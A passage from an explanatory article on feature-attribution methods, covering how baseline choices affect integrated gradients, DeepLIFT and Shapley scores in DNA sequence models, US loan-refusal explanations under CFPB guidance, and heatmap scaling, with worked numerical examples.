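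But slopes did very well in another simulation, where only 10 of 20 features affected the outcome. For each test case, Koenen and Wright took the ten features with the largest absolute scores and counted how many of them affected the outcome. With linear effects and with categories, the plain gradient separated used from unused features almost perfectly, even with little training data. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with a mean baseline were clearly worse. A used feature near its mean has a contribution near zero, so an unused feature with a bit of noise can score higher, but the used feature's slope is still large. Shapley-based methods, which average over many baselines, did best with curved effects and plenty of data.

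### Do methods disagree because of their baselines?

Koenen and Wright conclude that the well-known disagreement between attribution methods is "mainly caused by different baselines". They have a good argument for part of this. Suppose the output is x₁ + x₂, where x₁ averages 0 and x₂ averages 2, as two of the features do in one of their examples. Take a case with x₁ = 1.5 and x₂ = 2.2:

| Baseline | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
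|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Mean | 1.5 | 0.2 |

The ranking reverses, yet across many cases each feature's scores from the two baselines correlate perfectly, because they always differ by the same amount. Koenen and Wright found a similar pattern in COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend within two years. Except for plain gradients, the methods' scores for each feature were highly correlated across people, but the features ranked as most important for a given person still differed between methods. Studies of disagreement between methods usually compare rankings, so they would miss this correlation.

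"Mainly" is too strong, however. The simulations had no interactions and no correlated features, as Koenen and Wright acknowledge, and without those, the baseline is almost the only reason most contribution methods would give different scores. Integrated gradients, occlusion and the Shapley value must all give the same scores from the same baseline if a model is a sum of separate effects, but they gave three different answers for min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of zero. Correlated features are another source of disagreement, as the two kinds of Shapley value for the diabetes model showed. Sarpong and Commey list the baseline as only one of five choices behind such disagreements. The largest gap in Koenen and Wright's own results, between slopes and contributions, doesn't come from the choice of baseline, since a slope has none.

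Even a single method with a fixed replacement value can give contradictory explanations. In *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, Schlegel and Hänsch (2026) studied a network that finds floods in satellite radar images. They replaced one patch of the image at a time and measured the change in the predicted probabilities. Changing the replacement value changed the heatmaps, as expected. Changing the size and shape of the patches also changed them, even when the replacement stayed the same, and some of the resulting explanations were contradictory.

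In photographs, the effect of the baseline also varies from network to network. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) compared twelve baselines for a variant of integrated gradients and found no consistent pattern across networks. On one of them, EVA-02, five single-colour baselines all scored about 0.537 or 0.538 on a deletion test, where lower is better. A baseline made by shuffling blocks of the photograph scored 0.659. The five nearly equal scores suggest that moving the zero matters much less for some networks and purposes than it did for the digits, although the five heatmaps may still have differed, since different heatmaps can score equally well on such a test.

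## DNA letters: zeros that stand for absent categories

Unlike a temperature scale, which has an arbitrary zero, a category has no zero at all. DNA is a string of the letters A, C, G and T, which must be turned into numbers before a network can process them. Researchers usually do this with *one-hot coding*, which gives each position in the string four inputs: a 1 for the letter that is there and a 0 for each of the other three. An A becomes (1, 0, 0, 0) and a T becomes (0, 0, 0, 1).

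Gradient × input multiplies the three zeros by their slopes, so it always gives the absent letters a score of zero. Those zeros come from the coding and say nothing about what another letter would have done. Take a model that reads a single position:

f = 3x_A + x_C + x_G − x_T

If the letter is A, the output is 3 and gradient × input gives A a score of 3. The other letters score zero, even though changing the A to C or G would lower the output to 1, and changing it to T would lower it to −1.

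### An arbitrary offset

We can add 10 to all four weights and subtract 10 from the constant:

f = 13x_A + 11x_C + 11x_G + 9x_T − 10

Exactly one of the four inputs is 1 in any real sequence, so the two tens always cancel and every prediction stays the same. But the A now scores 13 instead of 3, and a T would score 9 instead of −1, so even the sign of a score is arbitrary.

Integrated gradients has the same problem with an all-zeros baseline. Four zeros stand for no letter, an input that never occurs. The two models give different outputs only for that input, where the first outputs 0 and the second −10. Converting the baseline along with the data solved the problem for the shifted images, but here the data haven't changed, so there is nothing to convert.

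Subtracting the mean of the four weights removes the offset. The means are 1 and 11, so the A scores 3 − 1 = 2 in the first model and 13 − 11 = 2 in the second. This is the same as measuring from a baseline of 0.25 for each letter and adding up the four scores:

3 × 0.75 − 1 × 0.25 − 1 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.25 = 2

13 × 0.75 − 11 × 0.25 − 11 × 0.25 − 9 × 0.25 = 2

Adding the four scores matters because separately they still depend on the offset. The score for A is 2.25 in the first model and 9.75 in the second.

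After the correction, a score of zero means a letter is exactly as good as the average of the four. A C would score zero here, even though changing it to an A would raise the output by 2 and changing it to a T would lower it by 2.

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016), the first paper on DeepLIFT, built this correction into the network by centring the weights of the first layer, so that an all-zeros input produced the average signal over the four letters. All the network's information about the sequence passes through that layer, so centring its weights also centres every slope.

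### How much the correction helps

Real networks pick up such offsets because nothing in training prevents it. The four inputs at a position always add up to 1, so the data don't determine what the network does for any other sum. Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, treat the four slopes at each position as an arrow. One part of the arrow lies along the flat surface where the inputs add up to 1, called the *simplex*, and the other is perpendicular to it. Subtracting the mean slope removes the perpendicular part.

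They tested this on 20,000 artificial sequences of 200 letters. They knew the right answer because they had inserted the *motifs*, short patterns of letters that particular proteins bind to, themselves. Sequences in the positive class had three to five motifs belonging to five chosen proteins, and the others had motifs from a larger pool. They trained four kinds of network 50 times each and corrected the scores from four methods: the plain gradient, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and expected gradients.

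The correction consistently moved the scores closer to the right answer. Majdandzic and colleagues call the improvement substantial, but an earlier version of the work, Majdandzic and Koo's *Statistical correction of input gradients for black box models* (2021), describes it as "small, but significant". The geometry is more consistent with the second description. One of their measures was cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of scores are exactly proportional. At a position where the arrow makes an angle θ with the simplex, the correction can raise this measure by at most 1 − cos θ, which is 0.13 at 30° and 0.5 at 60°. In the 2023 experiments, 20–40% of positions had angles above 30° and only 5–15% above 60°.

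The correction was also almost certain to raise cosine similarity. The four values at each position in the answer key add up to zero, so the perpendicular part of the arrow never matches it, and removing that part always raises a positive similarity. The other two measures are better evidence because they depend on whether positions inside motifs score higher than positions outside, and the correction could have made those results worse.

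Majdandzic and colleagues had no ground truth for real measurements of where proteins bind, so they used the average gradient of 50 networks as the reference. They also inspected maps from published models of gene regulation and rarely saw one that looked worse after correction. Larger random initial weights produced larger offsets. Since the correction takes one line of code, they recommend always applying it to gradient-based scores.

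The correction leaves some errors in place. Majdandzic and colleagues regard the part of the gradient along the simplex as supported by data, but real sequences occupy only the simplex's corners, where one input is 1 and the rest are 0. If we add 4x_A·x_C to the first model, its predictions don't change, because no position holds both an A and a C. But at an A, the slope for C rises from 1 to 5. The mean slope is now 2, and the corrected values are 1 for A and 3 for C. C therefore looks like the better letter, even though replacing the A with a C would still lower the output from 3 to 1.

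### Scores for letters that are not there

The slopes that gradient × input multiplies by zero can still be used to estimate what an absent letter would have scored if it had been there. This estimate is called a *hypothetical contribution score*. For gradient × input, the hypothetical scores are the slopes themselves, so in the first model they are 3 for A, 1 for C, 1 for G and −1 for T. For DeepLIFT, one keeps the multipliers from the actual sequence and substitutes the absent letter's difference from the baseline. Both are estimates because inserting the new letter might change the slopes or multipliers, as it does in the model with the extra term.

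Shrikumar, Tian and colleagues (2018) use these scores to find the motifs a network has learned in *Technical Note on Transcription Factor Motif Discovery from Importance Scores (TF-MoDISco)*. TF-MoDISco first adds up the ordinary scores in a window that slides along each sequence. It keeps windows whose totals are unusually far from zero, compared with totals from shuffled sequences or from a curve fitted to the small scores. By default, it adjusts the cut-off if fewer than 3% or more than 20% of windows pass. It then groups similar windows, and each group represents one motif.

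Hypothetical scores help with the grouping. The protein GATA1 binds to both GATAA and GATTA, which differ only in the fourth letter. In that position, the ordinary score for T is zero at the GATAA site and the ordinary score for A is zero at the GATTA site, so the sites look more different than they are. If the network recognizes the site with either letter, the hypothetical scores for A and T should be high at both sites.

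They also advise centring the hypothetical scores at each position when the scores come from GkmExplain, a method for another kind of model. When a network predicts several things at once, it may be more confident about some predictions than others, which puts their scores on different scales. TF-MoDISco therefore replaces each window's total with its percentile among all the totals for that prediction.

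### Which sequence stands for nothing?

The table shows how the score of the A in the first model depends on the baseline. Each row gives the sum of the four scores at that position.

| Baseline at this position | Score of the A |
|---|---|
| All zeros | 3, or 13 with the offset |
| 0.25 for each letter | 2 |
| Letter frequencies: 0.4 for A, 0.2 for each other letter | 1.6 |
| A shuffled sequence that has an A here | 0 |
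| A shuffled sequence that has a T here | 4 |

In the main DeepLIFT paper, Shrikumar and colleagues got sensible results for DNA both from letter frequencies and from averages over shuffled copies of each sequence. In a linear model, averaging over many simple shuffles gives the same result as using the sequence's own letter frequencies, so it would also give 1.6 in the table. But only the shuffled copies are real strings of letters, because letter frequencies make each position a mixture, such as 40% A.

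Many researchers now shuffle sequences while preserving how often each pair of neighbouring letters occurs. This breaks up the motifs but keeps the general composition. *A deep learning model captures position-specific effects of plant regulatory sequences* uses 10 shuffled copies per sequence, *MORC3 represses a tandem repeat enhancer to regulate interferon* uses 20, and *The evolution of gene regulation in mammalian cerebellum development* uses 100. In the plant study, some stretches of the input were masked and contained no letters. The researchers copied these stretches unchanged into every baseline, so the stretches automatically scored zero.

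A shuffled baseline also hides any reliance on composition. Suppose a model only counts the Gs and Cs. It produces the same output for every shuffled copy as for the original, so the scores add up to zero, although the model has used every letter. If half the letters are G or C, each G or C has an average score of 0.5 over many shuffles, and each A or T has an average of −0.5.

This method also gives each sequence its own baseline, which makes scores harder to compare between sequences. An A with the same effect scores 1.6 in a sequence that is 40% A and 2 in one with equal shares of the four letters. *Decoding promoter activity from DNA sequence using pre-trained language models* instead computes SHAP scores for six-letter chunks against randomly generated DNA. It treats these scores as comparable across promoters (the stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins) because they are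 additive. Additivity alone doesn't make them comparable, but a shared background removes the difference caused by separate baselines.

Other researchers use real DNA as a baseline. *Uncovering tissue-specific binding features from differential deep learning* ran integrated gradients with an all-zeros baseline and with ten real regulatory sequences where the protein under study did not bind. Comparison with the real sequences is meant to show what distinguishes a binding site from other active DNA.

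### DeepLIFT's test with two motifs

Shrikumar and colleagues tested DeepLIFT on artificial sequences of 200 letters, into which they inserted up to three copies of the motifs for GATA1 and another protein, TAL1. A quarter of the sequences had both motifs, a quarter only GATA1, a quarter only TAL1 and a quarter neither. They trained one network to predict whether each sequence had GATA1, whether it had TAL1 and whether it had both. All the methods that multiply by the input used the same letter frequencies as the baseline, so the baseline can't explain the differences between them.

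A good method should give TAL1 motifs high scores for the TAL1 question, low scores for the GATA1 question, and higher scores for closer matches. Guided backpropagation did not give the motifs low scores for the GATA1 question. Gradient × input scores jumped once a match reached a certain strength and hardly rose after that, so they could be too high for a weak match.

The question of whether both motifs are present resembles min(x₁, x₂), because neither motif is enough alone. Gradient × input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule sometimes gave a strong TAL1 match a total score of zero or less, even when both motifs were present. As before, these methods can give all the credit for a minimum to one feature. DeepLIFT's other rule, RevealCancel, corrected this and worked best in the network's last layer, with Rescale used in the earlier layers to reduce noise.

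RevealCancel scores also fell into tiers, because copies of a motif in the same sequence split the credit. A TAL1 motif in a sequence with three copies can therefore score lower than an identical motif in a sequence with one.

On real DNA, researchers often check scores by measuring how much the highest-scoring positions overlap a known motif. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026) points out that the overlap expected by chance is above zero and varies with the lengths of the motif and the sequence. For example, 5% of randomly chosen positions would fall inside a 10-letter motif in a 200-letter sequence, but only 1% would in a 1,000-letter sequence. An overlap of 6% is therefore barely better than chance in the shorter sequence, but six times the chance level in the longer one.

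### Changing the letters directly

One can measure the effect of another letter, rather than estimate it, by substituting that letter and running the model again. Biologists call this *in silico mutagenesis*. It is a form of occlusion in which the replacement is another letter, so every input is a valid sequence and the offset has no effect.

The results still need a point of comparison. *Global importance analysis* subtracts the prediction for the original sequence, so the letter present scores zero, whereas gradient × input gives zeros to the absent letters. *Decoding exon inclusion in the human brain reveals more divergent splicing mechanisms* subtracts the mean prediction over the four letters.

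| Scores in the first model | A (present) | C | G | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hypothetical scores | 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Hypothetical scores, centred | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Mutation, minus the original prediction | 0 | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| Mutation, minus the mean prediction | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

The offset of 10 would change only the first two rows. The third and fifth rows agree because the model is linear.

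Papers also summarise the fourth row in different ways. *Uncovering tissue-specific binding features from differential deep learning* adds the three changes to get −8 here, so a helpful letter gets a negative number. *Global importance analysis* takes the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives about 4.9 and loses the sign. *CROP*, a 2026 model of the changes that gene editing leaves in DNA, measures mutations relative to the original letter and then centres the values for display.

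The main drawback is computing time. *Improving deep models of protein-coding potential with a Fourier-transform architecture* notes that a sequence of L letters needs 3L extra runs, and argues for gradient-based approximations. In *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*, Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues (2026) present a Google DeepMind model that reads a million letters at a time. It takes up to a second per mutation on one processor, so testing every mutation in the whole input could take about five weeks. Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues mutate every letter only in short stretches around the site of interest, and use gradients to link genes to the distant stretches of DNA that regulate them.

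One of their examples is a small insertion that occurs in some leukaemias and switches on the gene TAL1. In the normal sequence, no mutation within 40 letters of the site had any predicted effect on the gene. With the insertion, mutations in the newly created motif and in a second motif nearby did have predicted effects. The zeros were correct, but only for the normal sequence.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Atlas* (2026) gives the AlphaGenome model's predictions for all 9 billion possible single-letter changes to the human genome, so for many purposes researchers can now look up a mutation instead of running the model.

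Mutagenesis is also easier to check, because a laboratory can make the same change. *Sequence–activity mapping and model-guided engineering of the phenol-responsive DmpR–Po σ54 promoter* compared predicted and measured effects in two parts of a bacterial promoter. It found rank correlations of 0.84 for 264 substitutions in one part and 0.68 for 78 in the other. It also used Deep SHAP to find which parts of the sequence contributed to the predictions. *Context-aware sequence-to-function model of human gene regulation* gives another reason to alter sequences directly. Its model predicts activity at many points along the DNA. Rerunning the model on an altered sequence shows the change at each point, whereas a gradient would require combining the predictions into one number first.

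But like other forms of occlusion, changing one letter at a time gives zeros to features that can replace each other, such as two copies of a motif when either is enough for the prediction. Contribution scores that use shuffled sequences as the baseline can still be nonzero for both copies, because shuffling usually destroys both.

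## A refused loan: comparing scores between people

Giving every DNA sequence its own shuffled baseline makes scores hard to compare between sequences. Lenders face the same difficulty when comparing scores between applicants, and US lenders have official guidance on which baseline to use. When a lender refuses an application, Regulation B entitles the applicant to the principal reasons. The regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), explains in its official commentary how a lender with a scoring system can find them.

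The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* allows the lender to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for either all applicants or those whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark. In both cases, the factors with the largest shortfalls are the reasons. The CFPB also accepts any other method that gives results substantially similar to either of these.

This text is still in force. The CFPB amended Regulation B in July 2026, but GAO (2026), the audit office of the US Congress, lists changes only to the provisions on disparate impact, discouragement of applicants and special purpose credit programs. However, the CFPB withdrew a 2022 circular on refusals by complex algorithms in May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*.

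Suppose a lender gives points for income, credit history and low debt, and the pass mark is 80.

| | Income | History | Debt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 20 | 30 | 20 | 70 |
| Average of all applicants | 40 | 35 | 30 | 105 |
| Shortfall | −20 | −5 | −10 | −35 |
| Average of just-approved applicants | 24 | 36 | 22 | 82 |
| Shortfall | −4 | −6 | −2 | −12 |

If we compare the refused applicant with all applicants, income is the main reason for the refusal and history matters least. If we compare them with applicants who were barely approved, history is the main reason. The CFPB accepts both answers.

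The shortfalls are contribution scores. Because a scorecard adds up separate effects, occlusion, integrated gradients and the Shapley value all give the same scores here.

Comparing her with the just-approved group seems better if she hopes to reapply, because it shows what separates her from people who barely passed. But it doesn't show the quickest way to gain the ten points she needs. Paying off a debt might do that sooner than years of punctual payments. The notice may not help her much either. The CFPB considers more than four reasons unlikely to be useful, and lenders need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant. They can write "length of residence" without adding that it was too short, so she may see neither the sign nor the size of any score.

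### Choosing the reference group

Many lending models are not simple sums, so they have no separate points to compare. *The Explanation Game*, by Luke Merrick and Ankur Taly, extends the comparison to any model with Shapley values. The method calculates the applicant's Shapley values using each member of the reference group in turn as the baseline, then averages the results. The averages add up to the model's output for the applicant minus its average output for the group. Sundararajan and Najmi call the version with one reference *baseline Shapley* and the averaged version *random baseline Shapley*.

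Merrick and Taly tried this on a model that predicts whether borrowers from Lending Club, an online lender, will default. They set the cut-off so that the model accepted 15% of applications. It refused one high-income borrower, whose predicted risk was 0.28. Positive scores in this table mean a higher risk.

| Reference group | Average risk | Recently opened accounts | Address | Credit score | Income | Debt-to-income ratio |
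|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Accepted applicants | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Recently opened accounts are the main reason in both rows. But the last three features appear irrelevant in the first row and account for almost a third of the total in the second. Sampling error was below 0.001, too small to explain the difference. Most of the people in the first comparison were also refused, and comparing one refused borrower with other refused borrowers does little to explain why the model refused her.

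A badly chosen reference group can produce a strange explanation. In another of Merrick and Taly's examples, a model gave a well-educated person a low probability of earning more than $50,000 a year. They drew reference values evenly from the whole range of each feature, as one existing method does. Capital gains then scored −0.79, and no other feature scored more than 0.04 in either direction. The person had no capital gains, but neither did over 90% of the people in the data. Drawing evenly from the range gives almost every imaginary reference person a capital gain, so the explanation attributes the low prediction almost entirely to this person's lack of one.

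Averages over a sensible group can mislead too. When a model predicted 210 bicycle rentals for a certain hour, the hour of the day had an average score of 3, yet it had the largest score, ignoring signs, in more than 60% of the individual comparisons. Its scores were positive against some hours and negative against others, so they mostly cancelled out in the average.

The number of references also matters. With 100 randomly chosen references, the hour's score was −10, with a 95% confidence interval from −36 to 15, so even its sign was uncertain. With the full test set as references, the interval was 0 to 5. Merrick and Taly recommend reporting such intervals and looking at the spread of the individual scores before relying on their average.

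### Credit for features the model never uses

The *marginal* Shapley value replaces absent features with values from anyone in the reference group, while the *conditional* Shapley value uses only people who share the applicant's values for the features that are present. The two agree when the features are independent, but otherwise they can differ greatly.

*The Explanation Game* gives the example of a moving company whose model recommends every man and no women. Half the applicants are men who are good at lifting, 40% are men who are not, and 10% are women who are not. The average output is therefore 0.9. The output for a man who is good at lifting is 1, which leaves a difference of 0.1 to divide among the input features.

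| Features present | Marginal average output | Conditional average output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Sex | 1 | 1 |
| Lifting | 0.9 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the marginal column, adding lifting never changes the output, so lifting scores 0 and sex scores 0.1. In the conditional column, whichever feature comes first raises the output to 1, because every good lifter in the data is a man. Each feature is first in half the orders, so each scores 0.05. The model uses only sex, but someone who saw the conditional scores would think it relied equally on lifting.

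Sundararajan and Najmi found another problem with conditional scores when values are rare. Suppose nobody else in the data has exactly the applicant's income, age or debt. Any one of these features is then enough to identify her, so whichever comes first in an order gets all the credit. Averaging over the orders gives every feature the same score, whatever the model does. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data discussed earlier would make the scores for body mass index and sex identical. One can treat similar values as equal, but the scores then depend on how similar the values must be.

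A conditional score can fall when a helpful feature rises. Suppose a lender gives 100 points for a steady job and 1 point for a landline. A third of applicants have both, a third have only the job and a third have only the landline. The landline's conditional score is about −8 for someone with both and about +16 for someone with only the job. Having no landline gets a positive score because every applicant without one has a steady job.

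The best argument for the conditional version is that it uses only realistic combinations of feature values. The marginal version may combine one person's age of 19 with another person's 30 years in the same job. The model never saw such an applicant in training, so its output may be meaningless, but that output still affects the score. Sundararajan and Najmi concede that baseline Shapley can create unrealistic inputs. Conditional scores stay close to the data, as Sarpong and Commey note, but they require estimating a conditional average for every set of features.

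If a model never sees applicants' sex but relies on something closely related to it, a conditional score for sex may reveal the connection, while the marginal score would be zero. But you can't tell from a non-zero conditional score whether the model uses the feature itself or only something correlated with it.

For refusal notices in the United States, the marginal version is the safer choice because the CFPB requires that the reasons relate only to factors the system actually scored. Lifting would violate that requirement.

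The CFPB also forbids lenders from leaving out a principal reason for a refusal. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a baseline that matches the applicant on everything she can't change, such as age, so that the explanation covers only what she can change. Age then scores zero even if it was the main cause of the refusal, so the scores may be useful for advising the applicant but are unsuitable for a statement of reasons.

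### Comparing one applicant with another

Suppose income scores −2 for one refused applicant and −4 for another. We can say that income counted twice as much against the second only if both scores come from the same method, model, output scale and baseline. Otherwise, they measure different things. Even then, the same score can have different consequences for different applicants, and people with the same income can get different scores.

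The first problem arises when a score is in log-odds but the reader is thinking in probabilities. Adding 1 to the log-odds of approval always multiplies the odds by about 2.7. This raises one applicant's probability from 0.12 to 0.27, a gain of 15 percentage points, but another's from 0.88 to 0.95, a gain of only 7. Computing the scores on the probability scale would show that difference, but each feature's score would then depend on how close the applicant's other features had already brought her probability to 0 or 1.

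Interactions between features cause a similar problem on any scale. If f = x₁ × x₂ and both baselines are zero, the Shapley value and integrated gradients both assign half the product to each feature. For two people with x₁ = 2, x₁ scores 1 for the person with x₂ = 1 and 5 for the person with x₂ = 5. Both scores are correct, but they differ because x₁ adds more to the output when x₂ is larger, so they can't show which person has the higher x₁.

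Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), at the bank Wells Fargo, prove in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* that the two methods agree for all such products. The methods disagree for x₁ × x₂². At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 5, the output is 50, and x₁ scores 25 with the Shapley value but about 16.7 with integrated gradients. Scoring two applicants with different methods could therefore create a difference where there is none. Feng and colleagues recommend baseline Shapley for tables of data because integrated gradients needs a smooth model, which rules out the decision-tree models common for such data.

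A lender might also want to give each applicant a personal baseline, such as the most similar applicant it approved. The next table shows two applicants who both have 20 points for income. The first is the applicant from the start of this section, whose most similar approved applicant has 26, 33 and 21 points. For the second, the most similar approved applicant has 34, 26 and 21 points.

| Applicant and baseline | Income | History | Debt | Total |
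|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, just-approved average | −4 | −6 | −2 | −12 |
| Second, just-approved average | −4 | −21 | −7 | −32 |
| First, most similar approved applicant | −6 | −3 | −1 | −10 |
| Second, most similar approved applicant | −14 | −11 | −6 | −31 |

With the shared baseline, income scores −4 for both applicants. With personal baselines, it scores −6 and −14, but only because the second applicant's counterpart has a higher income. The total to be explained also changes. If two applicants had 70 points each and their counterparts had 80 and 85, the totals would be 10 and 15 points.

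Personal baselines may still help applicants, since each can see how her application differs from a real one that succeeded. But an auditor who wants to know whether income counts more heavily against some people than others needs a shared baseline.

### A positive score does not mean "more would help"

Suppose a lender prefers applicants with about three credit accounts, and its model gives them 9 − (x − 3)² points, where x is the number of accounts. An applicant with four accounts gets 8 points, and one with none gets 0. With a baseline of zero accounts, the first applicant's four accounts contribute +8. But the slope at x = 4 is −2. A fifth account would reduce her points from 8 to 5, and closing one would raise them to 9.

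As with the employee's savings, the contribution shows what her existing accounts have added, not what another would add. If the baseline had been three accounts, the contribution would have been −1, and anyone who read it as advice would have been right only by luck.

The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues mentioned earlier covers mistakes of this kind under two conditions. First, the feature must be able to vary around its current value, and at least part of the baseline must lie outside the range of changes the user is asking about. Second, the model must come from a class flexible enough to behave in any given way within that range and to be piecewise linear elsewhere. Large enough ReLU networks meet the second condition.

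The proof keeps the model's behaviour near the applicant fixed and changes it farther away until the score reaches any chosen value. A rising model and a falling one can therefore have the same score. If someone uses the score to guess which kind of model it is, their worst-case probability of being right about a rising model and their worst-case probability of being right about a falling one add up to at most 1, the same total as for a coin toss.

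This doesn't apply to every lender. If a scorecard always gives more points for a higher income, everyone knows that a higher income would help, but they know it from the scorecard's design rather than the applicant's score.

Worst cases may be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. They considered models of the form axⁿ − x at x = 1, where a is a random number from a bell curve centred on zero. For a range of baselines, the score and the slope had different signs between a quarter and half of the time.

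They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, including one of credit applications. For 20 cases per dataset, they moved one feature up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded whether the output was higher on average after increases or decreases. They tested how well each method's scores predicted this result, and whether the scores could identify features to which the output was unusually sensitive.

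SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. On some of the five tabular datasets, the gradient did much better, as did SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the input. On the three image datasets, every method was close to guessing. For integrated gradients, using each feature's minimum as the baseline generally worked better than using zero, which here meant the feature's average, but both were often close to guessing.

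These experiments tested the effects of small changes, which is what sensitivity scores measure. They show that contribution scores are poor substitutes for slopes, but not that those scores measure contributions incorrectly. The images were a hard test for any method because each feature was a single pixel, and changing one pixel's value hardly affects most classifications.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend rerunning the model as a remedy, but the number of runs needed grows quickly with the number of features. They estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect, with no false alarms, more than 90% of cases in which changing ten features by up to 5% moves the output by more than 1%. This assumes a limit on how steeply the model's output can change. A lender checking only the number of accounts would need a handful of runs.

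Correlated features are a separate problem. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that when one group of features is correlated, scores for individual features can fail even for very simple functions. It also proves a positive result for scores given to whole groups.

### Two formulas in one model

Some lenders effectively use different formulas for different people, such as homeowners and renters. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2025) argues that in such cases Shapley values credit the wrong features, even when the features are independent and the values are computed exactly. Its simplest example has six features, each drawn uniformly from −1 to 1. The output is x₁ + x₂ if x₆ is zero or less and x₃ + x₄ otherwise.

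When a person's x₆ is negative, x₃ plays no part in her output. But if x₃ joins before x₆, it adds ½x₃ on average, because the model uses the formula containing x₃ for half of the reference values of x₆. If x₃ joins after x₆, it adds nothing. The Shapley value of x₃ is the average of these two cases, ¼x₃, and the same reasoning gives ¾x₁ for x₁. With x₁ = 0.2 and x₃ = 0.9, x₁ scores 0.15 and x₃ scores 0.225, so the feature the model didn't use gets the higher score.

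Amoukou and Brunel correctly conclude that Shapley values are not truly local, but that doesn't make ¼x₃ a mistake. The score compares the applicant with the reference people. The model uses the other formula for half of them, and giving one of them the applicant's x₃ would change the model's output for that person. The score is a mistake only if the reader wants to know which features the model uses for this applicant.

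Their alternative, R-LOCO, builds on leave-one-covariate-out, which measures how much predictions worsen without a feature. R-LOCO calculates this loss for every person and feature, groups people with similar patterns of losses, and gives each person her group's average loss for each feature. It requires only a set of inputs and outputs, not access to the model.

Amoukou and Brunel counted how many of the features in the active formula were among those each method scored highest. In the simplest example, R-LOCO found 97% of them, LIME 53% and Shapley values 41%. In a harder example with ten features and interactions, R-LOCO found 67% and the other two 44% each.

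The 41% is hard to reconcile with the exact values. If the top two features are chosen from x₁ to x₄, scores of ¾x₁, ¾x₂, ¼x₃ and ¼x₄ would put features from the active formula in those places about 80% of the time. The test's design also favours sensitivity scores. The comparison did not include the plain gradient, but in the simplest example its slopes are 1 for the two active features and 0 for the two inactive ones, so it would identify the active features perfectly.

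### Averaging over everyone

In the same example, averaging the losses over everyone hides which of the two formulas applies to each person. When x₆ is negative, leaving out x₁ or x₂ raises the average squared error by ⅓, and leaving out x₃ or x₄ doesn't change it. When x₆ is positive, the reverse is true. Over the whole dataset, each of the four features has an importance of ⅙, but no single person's output depends on all four, so whole-model importance is a poor guide to why a lender refused a particular applicant.

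Many people instead calculate a feature's importance to the whole model by averaging the absolute sizes of its Shapley values over a dataset. Averaging the signed scores wouldn't work, because positive and negative scores can cancel. In a linear model with the average applicant as the baseline, every feature's signed scores average to exactly zero.

The average absolute score shows how far a feature typically moves the output from the baseline, in either direction, for the people in that dataset. If it is zero, the feature scored zero for every one of them, but if it is merely small, the feature may still be decisive for a few. Suppose income moves every applicant's total by 1 point, up or down, while a past bankruptcy lowers the total by 50 points but affects only one applicant in 50. Both features have an average absolute score of 1.

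The result also depends on who is in the dataset. In a linear model, a feature's average absolute score is the size of its weight times its average distance from the baseline. If a lender applies the same model in a town where everyone earns the average income, the importance of income falls to zero, though its weight hasn't changed.

A large average also doesn't show that a feature makes predictions more accurate. If a network has learned a meaningless pattern in its training data, a feature may get large scores even though the predictions might improve without it. Leave-one-covariate-out and *Shapley effects* measure accuracy directly. Amoukou and Brunel describe Shapley effects as dividing up the share of the outcome's variation that the features explain.

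Taking absolute values also breaks completeness. If a model's two features score +3 and −3 for every applicant, everyone's output equals the baseline's. The average absolute scores are 3 and 3, which sum to 6 even though the difference from the baseline is zero.

Signed averages keep completeness, so they are useful for comparing groups. Suppose an auditor scores two groups of applicants from one shared baseline, and income's attribution averages −4 points in one group and −9 in the other. Income then accounts for 5 points of the gap between the groups' average totals, and the other features account for the rest.

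## Heatmaps: signed values, absolute values and rescaling

Averaging the absolute values of scores over many applicants hides whether a feature helped or hurt them. Similarly, a heatmap of a single photograph often hides whether each pixel raised or lowered the model's output. Programs usually change the scores in several steps before turning them into colours, and each step discards some information.

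### From scores to colours

A pixel in a colour photograph has three inputs, one each for red, green and blue, so it gets three scores. Suppose they are 3, −3 and 0. Their sum is 0, which makes the pixel look irrelevant. The sum of their absolute values is 6, and the largest absolute value is 3. Only the signed sum preserves completeness, but it hides scores that cancel between colours.

The program can then keep negative scores and use two colours, such as red for support and blue for opposition. Alternatively, it can take absolute values, which makes opposition look like support, or set negative scores to zero, which makes opposition look like irrelevance.

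*Clipping* replaces scores beyond a chosen limit with the limit itself. If four pixels score 1, 2, 3 and 100, the first three are almost invisible on a scale that runs to 100. With a limit of 3 they become distinguishable, but the pixels that scored 3 and 100 now look the same.

Finally, the program fits the scores to the range of the colour scale. *Min-max scaling* subtracts the lowest score in the map from every score, then divides by the difference between the highest and lowest scores. The table shows the results of this method and some alternatives for two three-pixel maps.

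| Treatment | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 4, −4, 0 | 0.04, 0.01, −0.02 |
| Min-max scaling | 1, 0, 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0 |
| Absolute values, then min-max scaling | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0.33 |
| Negatives set to zero, then min-max scaling | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0.25, 0 |
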